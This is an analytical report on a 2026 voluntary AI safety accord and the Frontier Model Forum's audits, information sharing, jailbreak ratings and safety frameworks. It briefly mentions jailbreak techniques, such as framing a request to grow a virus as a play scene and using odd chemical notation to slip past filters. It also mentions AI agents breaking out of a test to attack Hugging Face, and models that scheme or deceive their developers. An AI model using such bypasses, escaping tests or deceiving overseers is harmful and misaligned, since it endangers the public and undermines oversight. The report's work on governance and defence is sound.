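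The meeting produced one other joint position, on a subject outside the four layers. Recent AI discoveries in cryptography had raised fears about the encryption that protects data. Task force members and the companies "reiterated the government's assessment" that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The assessment may well be right, but the statement does not show how many of the six competitors had examined the question themselves before endorsing it alongside officials.

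### What nobody has defined

The most obvious gap concerns the auditors. Accountants who audit listed companies follow published rules and answer to regulators. Under the accord, an AI auditor need only be independent and external, and no test of either quality has been reported. It is unclear what expertise an auditor needs, or whether it may also sell the company other services. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO*, "Who audits the AI auditors?" The question is a good one, although her company sells accredited AI assurance services and she would gain if accreditation were required.

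The standard is also unclear, since each company writes its own. The controls are supposed to cover "critical areas", but officials and companies have not finished defining those areas, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Semafor's. One company could limit the critical areas to cyberattacks and biological weapons, leaving out the risk that a model deceives its own developers, while a rival could treat that risk as the most critical.

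Outsiders may not learn which choice a company has made. The roadmap is the only one of the five December steps that requires a company to announce anything. A company could hire an auditor without naming it, receive a damning report, and show that report only to its directors. The 2023 commitments were more open in this respect because they included a promise to publish safety evaluation results for significant new models.

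A company that misses a deadline faces no stated penalty. Trump argues that the companies already have enough to lose: "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake." This is plausible for a disaster that makes the news, but much less convincing for a quiet failure, such as an audit that a company keeps postponing, because customers and investors won't know to punish the company for it.

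The companies could fill all of these gaps with shared definitions, and they have promised to meet regularly. If one signatory paid an accounting firm for a two-week review of its paperwork, while another gave specialist testers three months with its models, the second would have spent more and risked more embarrassment for the same claim of compliance. It would have good reason to press for a shared definition of an audit, and the first company would have good reason to want a loose one. The task force could settle the definition instead. Clayton's group has already agreed dates, which shows that it is willing to fill in some of what the accord left blank.

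### How people received it

Trump spoke of companies "policing each other" and called the accord "morally binding". He also compared it to a constitution, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. Johnson called it "a statement of principles" and of voluntary commitments. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

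One of Trump's arguments for self-policing is hard to reconcile with the text he signed. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters, because they are so complex. That difficulty would also apply to the external auditors, who have to do exactly that. If they can manage it, so could government inspectors with the same access and skills.

The accord drew support from people who prefer self-regulation but wanted more detail. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the framework "in many ways a positive step" but said other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord aimed to balance regulation with room for innovation,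 and that companies also need that room to improve safety.

A colleague at the same university, the computer scientist Robin Jia, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing". Jia argued that the leading laboratories' intentions have to match the public interest, and that incidents like the recent hacks will do more damage as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the harm, because the public suffers the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions. An audit does not change that incentive, so a company with excellent controls may still release a risky model early if it expects a rival to release one first and others to suffer the damage.

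Companies already face some liability. Duball notes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and a warning in Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Lawsuits might make the accord work better if companies feared having to explain in court why they ignored their auditors, but they might also lead companies to ask for vaguer audit reports. Congress seems unlikely to pass a federal statute soon. Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI, and that agreement in Congress was "elusive".

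Some signatories did not present the accord as a full answer. Amodei said that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks "is still under discussion", and Zuckerberg called the text "a start". Microsoft, one of the companies that did not sign, has since asked for considerably more. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, proposes that governments test the most advanced models before release and that the law require this testing. The missing signature therefore does not imply opposition to oversight. A law would also bind Microsoft's competitors, so the proposal suits a company that worries about being undercut by less careful rivals.

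### The review framework that the public could not read

Besides the accord, the administration drew up a voluntary framework for AI developers in 2026 to support Trump's 2 June executive order on AI innovation and security. Under this framework, the federal government gets priority access to frontier models and reviews them before their wider release. The administration kept the framework confidential.

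On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the accord. They included the Center for Democracy and Technology, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and the free-market group Americans for Prosperity. These groups disagree about how much regulation AI needs, so the letter is harder to dismiss as a demand for more regulation. The signatories accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions for national security, but they wanted to see the standards, requirements, structure and operational details (ARI, 2026).

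The letter argued that if only the largest companies see the framework, smaller and open-source developers cannot prepare for a review on the same terms, and the arrangement may entrench the companies already in it. It also argued that Congress needed the text while it worked on its own rules for frontier AI. It is unclear whether the administration has since released the framework.

Outsiders cannot judge whether a company has kept a secret commitment, because they cannot compare what it did with what it promised. Suppose a company gives officials access to a new model on Monday and releases it on Tuesday. The company has broken its commitment if the framework calls for a month of review, but has kept it if the framework calls only for access before release. The company and the officials may both say they are satisfied, and they may be right, but outsiders cannot check this without knowing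 the terms.

Coordination is hard to detect for the same reason. If three developers each held back a new model for exactly thirty days, they might have been following the framework, without any agreement between them. Or they might have agreed on thirty days among themselves, either to give officials more time than the framework required or to give them less than it allowed. The public record would look the same in each case, and only people who had read the framework could tell the difference.

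## The Frontier Model Forum: membership, powers and information sharing

Four of the six companies that signed the 2026 accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) already meet in the Frontier Model Forum, and could use it to work out privately what the accord requires of them. Holding one another to a common position would be harder, because the Forum has very little visible authority over its members.

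### A small trade association

The founders announced the Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after the first round of White House commitments. That day Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, described it as a trade organisation that would try to shape regulation and suggested it might be the first true AI lobby. The Forum's 501(c)(6) tax status would allow it to lobby, but it has a policy against doing so.

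That policy still allows plenty of contact with government. The Frontier Model Forum answered five US government consultations between September 2024 and March 2026, according to its *Publications*. In June 2026 its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified before a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) promised not to advocate specific policy measures. He then advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones, and asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. This falls far short of campaigning against a bill, but the Forum runs one of those existing channels, so its members would benefit from both recommendations.

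The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives its operating revenue as $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025, an average of about $500,000 in fees per member in the second year. Siviq, a website that presents data from non-profits' tax filings, lists the Forum's 2024 expenses as $1,026,420, about half its revenue. The Forum reports that 55% of that year's spending went on programmes, which would be about $565,000. This budget can pay for a small staff and meetings but not for inspections of six frontier developers, and most of the technical knowledge in the Forum's guidance has to come from the companies themselves.

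Each member has one seat on the operating board. Five of the six directors named in the annual report work in policy, global affairs or AI governance, among them Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. Amazon's director has a broader title that covers AI and machine learning at its cloud business. People in such jobs often handle their companies' dealings with governments, so they would be well placed to compare how they interpret a commitment, but their job titles don't show what they actually discuss. The tax data lists a single class of voting members, which suggests that the four founders have no formal advantage over Amazon and Meta.

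When the Frontier Model Forum was launched, its founders promised to set up an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds "over the coming months". In September 2024 the Forum was still promising a board, with members from academia and civil society. Its current description of its governance no longer mentions one. Outside experts advise some of its working groups, including one on biological risks, but the companies govern the Forum.

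### Who can join

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, an applicant must meet three criteria. The first is having the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. For this purpose, the Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company can therefore meet this criterion with a model that trails several newer ones. The Forum says it deliberately chose a broad definition.

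The second criterion is a track record on safety. The company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks. It must show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a model's deployment. It must also support safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society. Finally, it must take part in the Forum's workshops and activities and help fund its safety work for at least three years.

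The Frontier Model Forum noted in a report on cyber risks that every member had published a safety framework by February 2026. A company must have published guidelines of this kind to join, which may help explain why members did so well in Wang and colleagues' ranking. The requirement explains less about the four founders' results, because they set up the Forum and didn't have to apply.

Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the day before the companies announced their commitments in Seoul. Meserole named the same six members in June 2026, and the Forum has announced no others since. Developers outside the Forum include SpaceX's xAI, Mistral AI and all the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul. It is unclear whether any of them has applied, or who judges an applicant's evidence. If the board does, an applicant's competitors decide whether it may join.

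### What the Forum can do to a member that breaks a promise

The Frontier Model Forum's published accounts of its membership, governance and funding contain no rules for monitoring members, hearing complaints or expelling anyone. The founders promised a charter in 2023, but neither a charter nor bylaws appear among the Forum's publications. Either document may well include a way to remove a member, as those of many associations do.

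The Forum also has no published process for checking that members still meet its admission criteria. If a member withdrew its safety framework, it would no longer meet the standard for a new applicant, but no public rule would require it to leave. The other five would have good reasons not to expel it. They would lose one of six sources of warnings about attacks and, if all six pay equal fees, a sixth of the budget. An expulsion would also draw attention to a failure in their own association.

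Only informal pressure remains. A company's safety staff may find it uncomfortable to explain to their counterparts why they skipped a test, and the Forum could leave a company out of a joint statement. Such pressure can work among people who deal with each other regularly, but outsiders cannot see it, and it falls well short of the monitoring and penalties at degree five of the coordination scale.

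Three of the Forum's founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have been planning a standards body with a more formal role. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they wanted it to operate without government oversight and to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says the body is modelled on FINRA, the industry-run regulator of American brokerage firms. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify outside auditors, which the 2026 accord needs but does not provide for.

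FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the industry, and a federal agency supervises it. The companies had first wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The reports do not specify what the planned authority could do to a company that ignored its standards. Three founders of the Forum would set up a new body instead of giving it these tasks, which suggests that they don't think the Forum is suited to the work. They may also have found that Amazon, Meta or Microsoft did not want a stricter regime.

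### How the information-sharing agreement works

The Forum began by sharing information its members had already published. It alerted researchers at the other companies to Anthropic's descriptions of several jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to bypass its safeguards) and to OpenAI's reports on the threats it was seeing. Over about a year, members' experts and lawyers also worked out what the companies could voluntarily tell each other and what legal protection they would need. On 28 March 2025, the Forum reported in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that every member had signed the agreement.

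The agreement covers three kinds of information:

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that weaken a model's safety, security or intended working | Jailbreaks; training data that someone has poisoned |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Likely attackers; their methods; technical traces they leave |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with biological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; acting autonomously |

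Members may share information in these categories only with other members. The agreement is voluntary, and no published term requires them to share. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, limits recipients to using the information for nine purposes. Most are technical, such as detecting threats, testing models, repairing safeguards and preparing for incidents, but one is to inform "internal policies, governance frameworks, and compliance procedures" that directly concern AI safety and security.

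Suppose one member discovers that its model will explain how to grow a dangerous virus if asked to do so as a scene in a play. It can send the prompts to the other five members as a vulnerability. Their engineers can try the prompts on their own models, add them to their tests and train the models to refuse. A sales team could not use the report to tell customers that a rival's product is unsafe, but a policy team could use it to rewrite the company's rule on when a jailbreak is serious enough to delay a launch. If all six companies rewrote their rules after reading the same report, the rules might converge without any agreement between the companies.

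The narrow categories exclude prices and customer lists, but not everything of commercial interest. A company that warns its rivals about an unreleased model's hacking ability also reveals how far its research has progressed. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law. It does not explain who checks a message before it is sent, or what happens to a recipient that uses one for a purpose outside the nine permitted. Meserole's request for clearer guidance suggests that the companies' lawyers still see some risk in the arrangement.

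Governments are not part of the agreement so far, although the 2023 promise was to work toward sharing information with them as well as with other companies. Members can still brief officials directly, and Meserole told Congress that many developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government. The agreement also does not include the potential victims of an attack. A warning that AI agents could break out of a test and attack other companies would fit the third category, but Hugging Face, which suffered such an attack in July 2026, is not a member and could not have received a warning through the agreement.

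### What members have shared

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* confirmed that members had shared the kinds of information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. By May the Forum credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no examples of these improvements and no figures for how often companies shared information or how many of the six did so. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had described the details of the agreement's implementation and use as unclear. The Forum has since published the permitted uses, but outsiders still cannot tell whether a given member contributes regularly or only reads what others share.

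According to its February update, the Forum used the shared material to produce resources for handling "dual-use" prompts on cyber and biological subjects, meaning questions that might come from a researcher or from an attacker. The resources include datasets for testing models and documents on emerging practice for how models answer. Deciding when a model should answer such questions is a large part of managing these risks. The exchange of information (degree two) has therefore led to shared guidance on how to act, which is close to agreement on what a promise requires (degree three). The Forum said it hoped to reveal more about these resources later in the year. It also plans to circulate some tools that it considers too sensitive to publish.

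Secrecy is reasonable here because a document that explains exactly which virology questions a model should refuse would help someone get round the refusals. But secrecy also makes coordination harder to see. If six models began to refuse the same borderline question in the same month, the cause might be an unpublished Forum document, a new public test or a news story that worried all six companies.

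The Forum wants to keep this exchange separate from official incident reporting. In the May 2026 brief, it defines information sharing as a continuing exchange meant to prevent harm, incident reporting as a formal notice to an authority after a defined event, and incident response as containing and repairing the damage. In slides with the same title for a NIST workshop, the Forum added that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

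The brief's main argument for the separation is that companies will hold back if telling a competitor about a near miss also obliges them to report it to a regulator. This is plausible, and the Forum cites aviation and nuclear energy as industries that offer lessons on organising this kind of information sharing. Reports of near misses are often more useful to other engineers than to an official. But the separation would also favour the members, since they could discuss a problem with each other before telling the government, or without telling it at all. The brief also recommends that companies with a duty to report should help define what they must report, and that deadlines should leave time for thorough analysis. A regulator might accept both recommendations and still want to hear about a serious incident on the first day.

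The Forum plans to extend the exchange, including through a trial with non-member frontier developers and more channels to governments. In May it described the sharing to date as a pilot among its six members.

### Sharing information about distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 brief, *Adversarial Distillation*, is about outsiders who distill a developer's models covertly, often in breach of the terms of use. They might ask a model a large number of difficult science questions, get it to write out its reasoning, and train their own model on the answers. The Forum is concerned that the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards.

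A single developer may struggle to spot this, since students and researchers ask hard science questions too. If an operation spreads its questions over three companies' models, it might look harmless to each company but be obvious once they compare what they have seen. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to exchange information about such attempts by Chinese competitors. The report relied on unnamed sources. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

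This is the best-documented use of the channel, but it is weak evidence of how companies keep their promises to governments. The 2023 commitments deal with the theft of model weights, whereas distillation copies a model's abilities without taking the weights. The companies also have a commercial reason to cooperate. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in annual profit, according to one of Bloomberg's sources. The agreement permits members to use shared information only for safety and security, but blocking a copier's account protects both the public and the company's sales, so a rule about purposes cannot separate the two.

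### A shared scale for jailbreaks

In November 2026 the Forum came closer to the commitments when it published a method for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, which security teams use to score flaws in ordinary software. The method combines four scores: how much capability the attacker gains, how wide a range of tasks the jailbreak covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover (Frontier Model Forum, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*). A sentence that anyone can paste into a chat to get expert help with every stage of an attack would rate far above a trick that takes a specialist two days and yields one minor exploit.

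The 2023 promises on red-teaming and on rewards for outsiders did not specify how serious a weakness had to be before it mattered. The rating method, which competitors developed together and in public, begins to fill that gap. Hart Rossman, a security executive at Amazon Web Services, said that the industry had previously lacked an "agreed-upon methodology" for judging how serious a bypass is. The method reaches degree three on the scale but not degree four, because a rating carries no obligation. One member could fix a top-rated jailbreak within a day and another within a month, and both could truthfully say they use the Forum's method.

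Outsiders may send comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum will then review them "in consultation with our members", so the companies keep control of the text. The Forum also plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. This is the right thing to check, because if two companies applied the scale differently, their reports would look comparable when they were not.

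Executives from five of the six members endorsed the method in the announcement. No Meta executive was quoted, but that does not show that the company objects. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had published an early draft of its own severity scale for jailbreaks, which it was developing with partners in its Glasswing cybersecurity programme. The Forum's announcement does not mention that draft, so it leaves open whether the shared scale grew out of it. The scale's origin matters because a company whose method becomes the industry's has fewer changes to make than its rivals.

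### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum also pays for tests, which influences how companies test their models. Its four founding companies and a group of philanthropic backers financed the $12 million AI Safety Fund, which dates from late 2023. The philanthropic backers were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The first round of grants awarded $4 million to 12 recipients. The second, in November 2025, awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content.

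One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which the research organisation SecureBio built to measure whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Another went to Nemesys Insights for a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. SecureBio's test has 322 questions, some with original photographs and microscope images, and is available to companies' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. If several developers report results on it, they may have chosen it without coordinating because it was the best test available, even though some of these companies helped to pay for it.

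The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, originally managed the fund. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. An association of AI developers now runs a fund for research into the dangers of its members' products. The grants may be excellent, but researchers who want another have a reason to be careful about embarrassing the members.

### Which of the 2023 commitments the Forum works on

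The Forum says it focuses mainly on severe risks to public safety and security, especially from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Its publications closely match this focus. By the end of July 2026 it had listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, several of them on how to write and apply safety frameworks. These publications cover some of the eight White House commitments thoroughly but do not address others.

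| 2023 commitment | The Forum's published work | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Briefs on red-teaming and safety evaluations; a report on third-party assessments; the jailbreak ratings | Strong on weapons, cyberattacks and agents; nothing specific on discrimination |
| 2. Information sharing | The 2025 agreement and reports on its use | Strong between members; little yet with governments |
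| 3. Security of weights | Briefs on basic security practices and on securing AI agents | Moderate |
| 4. Reports from outsiders | The jailbreak ratings, which can help to rank what outsiders find | Slight; no guidance on bounties |
| 5. Marking AI content | No brief or report; some grants on synthetic content | Almost none |
| 6. Public reporting | A brief on which biosafety results to publish | Partial |
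| 7. Research on societal risks | No brief or report on bias or privacy | Almost none |
| 8. Society's challenges | A brief on using AI for cyber defence | Slight |

The promise in the sixth row, rated "partial", deserves closer attention because it let each company decide which results were responsible to disclose. In a March 2025 brief, the Forum proposed three tiers for results on biological risks: some for the public, some for trusted experts only and some for nobody outside the company. It described the tiers as preliminary thinking across its member firms, which means that competitors had discussed how much of a promised report the public should see. Some limits are necessary, because publishing instructions for making a pathogen would be reckless. But the tiers also give a company a respectable reason to withhold results that embarrass it. If several companies' reports omit the same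 information, the brief may be one reason.

The gaps in the table are also useful evidence. If members behaved alike on watermarks or research into bias, the Forum's known work probably wouldn't be the reason. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) would be a better explanation for similarities in how they mark AI-generated images and audio. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded it in 2021, two years before the White House sought voluntary commitments from AI companies, and its members include news organisations and camera makers as well as AI developers.

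C2PA publishes a technical standard for recording where a file came from. An image generator that follows the standard attaches a record to the picture, naming the tool and describing what it did. It also computes a digital fingerprint of the picture and signs the whole record with a cryptographic key. A viewer's software can check the signature and recompute the fingerprint. If someone has altered the picture without updating the record, the new fingerprint won't match the recorded one. An editing program that follows the standard adds its own record, so the file carries its history. A screenshot or careless upload can strip the record away, which is why some developers also hide a watermark in the image.

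Companies could keep that part of the fifth commitment by joining this work, without involving the Forum. Anyone can read the standard and check a file against it, which the public cannot do with the Forum's documents on dual-use prompts. C2PA specifies the format of the record, but each developer still decides which of its products attach one and whether its own apps and social networks show it to people viewing the picture.

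## Forum guidance and the safety frameworks that companies published

Companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and twelve companies have published one. The Forum advised them on what a framework should contain. These documents are all public, so outsiders can compare them. If the Forum's advice shaped the frameworks, it should have been published before them, and Forum members' frameworks should follow it more closely than those of other companies.

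### Which came first

The Frontier Model Forum dates all its guidance, but the dates for some companies' first frameworks are less exact. In this table, "by" means that the company published its framework on or before the date given.

| Date | Forum guidance | First frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | | Anthropic |
| Late 2023 | | OpenAI |
| By 21 May 2024 (Seoul summit) | | Google DeepMind |
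| 31 July 2024 | Best practices for safety evaluations | |
| 8 November 2024 | Components of safety frameworks | Magic (by this date) |
| 20 December 2024 | Two taxonomies of safety evaluations | |
| 3 February 2025 | | Meta |
| 7 February 2025 | Thresholds | |
| By March 2025 | | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| 22 April 2025 | Capability assessments | |
| 12 May 2025 | Biosafety thresholds | |
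| 18 June 2025 | Risk taxonomy and thresholds | |
| 30 June 2025 | Mitigations | |
| 4 August 2025 | Third-party assessments | |
| 13 February 2026 | Cyber risks | |

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, a month before the Frontier Model Forum announced its executive director. In its annual report, the Forum claims "a key role in pioneering" these frameworks, but that description fits its later work on refining them better than it fits their origin.

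Early on, the Forum clearly drew on companies' ideas. Its November 2024 brief cites the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, along with METR's comparison of the first three. Its February 2025 brief describes a type of threshold that Meta had published four days earlier.

At most eight companies could have used the November brief when writing their first framework, and they had three months before the Paris summit. The February brief probably came too late. The file name of Amazon's framework ends in "2-7-final-2-9", which suggests the company finished it two days after that brief appeared. But the Forum may have influenced its members more than the publication dates suggest, because their experts contributed to the briefs and could have known their contents in advance.

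The cluster of frameworks published around February 2025 reflects the Seoul deadline. By September 2024, another 13 companies had signalled that they would meet it, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Because the deadline explains the timing, any evidence of the Forum's influence has to come from the frameworks' texts.

### What the first briefs recommended

The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* draws on interviews and workshops with members' safety experts. It recommends that companies consult specialists in each risk, test the finished product as well as the model inside it, vary the wording of their test questions, and cover both ordinary use and deliberate attack. It also recommends that they consider publishing some test questions and keeping others secret, so that outsiders can judge a test without the answers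 leaking into future models' training data.

The brief also recommends that companies consider measuring marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do without it. If a search engine already gives clear instructions for making an explosive, a model that repeats them adds little risk. The frameworks that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft later published all compare a model with existing tools. Of the Forum's advice, this is the recommendation that members most plausibly followed, but the Forum had consulted the same companies before making it, so they may have been following their own ideas.

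The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from November 2024, interprets the Seoul promise directly. It divides a framework into five components:

1. **Risk identification:** which severe risks the company is watching for.
2. **Thresholds:** the point at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and the point at which the risk is unacceptable without them.
3. **Assessments:** how and when the company will test whether a model has reached a threshold.
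4. **Mitigation:** what safeguards it will apply, and what it will do if they aren't enough.
5. **Governance:** how it will make sure that staff follow the framework, and how it will update it.

Footnotes match each component to numbered paragraphs of the Seoul commitments. The Forum called the list "a preliminary consensus among member firms about how to structure safety frameworks" but acknowledged that other approaches might also meet the commitments.

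Most of the list restates the Seoul text, so a company could have used similar headings without reading the brief. The Seoul text may have borrowed from members of the Frontier Model Forum, three of which already had frameworks. The Forum also took part in the summit.

The Seoul commitments left open which risks are severe. In its brief, the Forum named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyberattacks. It also treated thresholds based on a model's capabilities as current best practice.

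The summary table in the Forum's brief lists a commitment to "pause development or deployment to the public". This may be loose drafting, but it is weaker than the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model in the extreme case. A company could satisfy the Forum's wording by withholding a dangerous model from customers while its own engineers continued to use it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* compares four ways to set a threshold. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A risk threshold is a maximum probability of a given harm. Aviation regulators use such thresholds, but AI developers lack the accident records needed to estimate the probability. A capability threshold is a specific ability, such as giving clear instructions for making a deadly pathogen.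 In its outcome-based approach, Meta starts with a catastrophe and assesses whether the model would uniquely help someone cause it. The Forum judged capability thresholds an "effective compromise" between measurability and relevance, but did not ask members to use them.

### How firm the "emerging industry consensus" was

In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum moved from the structure of safety frameworks to the thresholds in them. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) announced an "emerging industry consensus" that a model needs closer scrutiny if it would significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use biological weapons. The Forum based this on discussions among its members and with biosafety experts from universities and government. It described its members' thresholds as "slight variations" on this threshold.

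| Company | Whom the model would help | What the company compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A non-expert | Other public research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google | Someone with few resources | Not stated in the threshold |
| Meta | Small groups of low or moderate skill | Existing tools, including other frontier models |
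| Microsoft | A low-skilled person, at its highest risk level | Currently available tools and information |
| OpenAI | A novice with basic technical training | Tools available in 2021 |

The entries in the last column differ enough that two members could test identical models and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose that anyone can already download a model that guides novices through most of the work of making a weapon, and a company then builds another that is equally helpful. The new model offers a great deal of help compared with the resources of 2021 or 2023, but no more than people can already get from the model they can download.

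The companies had also not agreed on how much help is "significant". The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged that each developer still had to use its own judgement, and suggested that it "may be useful to establish consensus" on the word. Nine months later, the Forum repeated that suggestion word for word in its report on cyber risks. It gave no sign that members had settled the question privately in the meantime.

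The cyber report claims a second consensus, this one based only on discussions among member companies. It identifies two common thresholds: whether a model would significantly help people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it could carry out a whole attack by itself. The report's table gives little support for the first. Microsoft's thresholds mention low-skilled attackers and Amazon's mention a moderately skilled one, but the other four companies' thresholds don't mention skill. The second has more support, since automation appears in the thresholds of at least four members. The Forum may have overstated the agreement, or its members may have agreed in discussion on something they had not yet written into their frameworks.

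The Frontier Model Forum's position on autonomous AI also changed. In November 2024, the Forum saw no broad consensus on whether frameworks should cover risks from increasingly autonomous systems. By June 2025, it listed advanced autonomous behaviour alongside CBRN and cyber threats as an area of emerging consensus. Several members had published frameworks in between. Five of the six frameworks now cover autonomy or the automation of AI research, while Meta's covers only cyber, chemical and biological risks. The Forum accommodated this difference by writing that every member covers at least two of the three areas. Here it seems to have summarised what members were already doing.

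The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* offers a "field-wide perspective" but draws mainly on members' practices, which are a narrow basis for claims about a whole industry. It sorts tests into three types. A company can compare a new model's scores with those of an older model that it considers safe. It can test for a skill that would remove an obstacle, such as guiding novices through laboratory work. Or it can have novices attempt a harmless simulation of an attack, with and without the model, and measure the difference. The report mostly presents these as options, which developers may combine or replace with another method that rigorously links evidence to a conclusion about safety.

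The Frontier Model Forum's June report on mitigations leaves companies similar room to choose. It describes five kinds of mitigation: removing dangerous material from training data, training models to refuse harmful requests, detecting misuse, restricting access, and helping governments and other outsiders defend themselves. The Forum notes that other approaches may be equally valid and that no single list suits every model, so a company could cite the report in support of very different safeguards.

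### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

The disagreement over baselines matters for coordination because some companies have tied their safeguards to those of their competitors. The Frontier Model Forum set out the relevant clauses from members' frameworks in its June 2025 report on thresholds.

OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival has verifiably released a similarly capable system without comparable protections. It must first confirm that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, then announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic may reconsider its safeguards if another developer has passed a danger threshold, or soon will, without equivalent measures. It promises to remain more cautious than that developer and to press for regulation. Under Google's framework, the company's adoption of some protocols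 may depend on whether others across the field adopt similar ones.

Under these clauses, one careless release by a company might lead three of its competitors to relax their safeguards in the same month without any agreement between them. This would look to outsiders like a joint decision, even though each company had followed its own published rule.

The Forum explained that companies want such flexibility because a developer that holds to a fixed baseline may fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards. But it also warned that "risk creep" can follow if each developer measures only what its model adds to existing risks. Ten models might each add too little risk to cross a threshold but add a lot together.

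The Forum thought that "harmonized practices" across the industry would help. One option it described was for developers to commit to standards at least as strict as the prevailing baseline, and to share enough information about their safeguards, publicly or privately, to make this possible. Adopting this option would give members an agreed minimum, which is degree four on the coordination scale, but the Forum did not report that anyone had accepted it.

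### What counts as a third-party assessment

Several commitments raise the question of what outsiders should do when they check a company's safety work. The Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 report on third-party assessments addresses it by identifying three functions, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. If a company concludes that its model is not quite capable of helping a novice grow a dangerous virus, an assessor could rerun the tests, ideally with a nearly identical model and the original prompts and scoring rules. This may expose a programming error, or a result that changes when someone slightly rewords a question. The assessor could also review the method, because a test of microbiology knowledge may not measure whether the model can troubleshoot a failed experiment.

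A broader review would follow the company's reasoning from the test results to its decision to release the model. The reviewer would look for mistakes such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. Such a review requires thorough documentation and enough time to question the developer. It is still seriously limited, as the Forum acknowledges, because documents describe how safeguards should work and may not show how they perform under attack.

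Outside assessors use their own methods to make assessments more robust. The Forum's examples are METR, which has its own tasks for measuring how well models can do AI research, and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model is scheming. Assessors may need a version of the model with less safety training, because refusals can mask a model's knowledge. Other outsiders attack the safeguards. For example, a chemist might write a forbidden compound in an unusual notation to see whether the filter still detects it.

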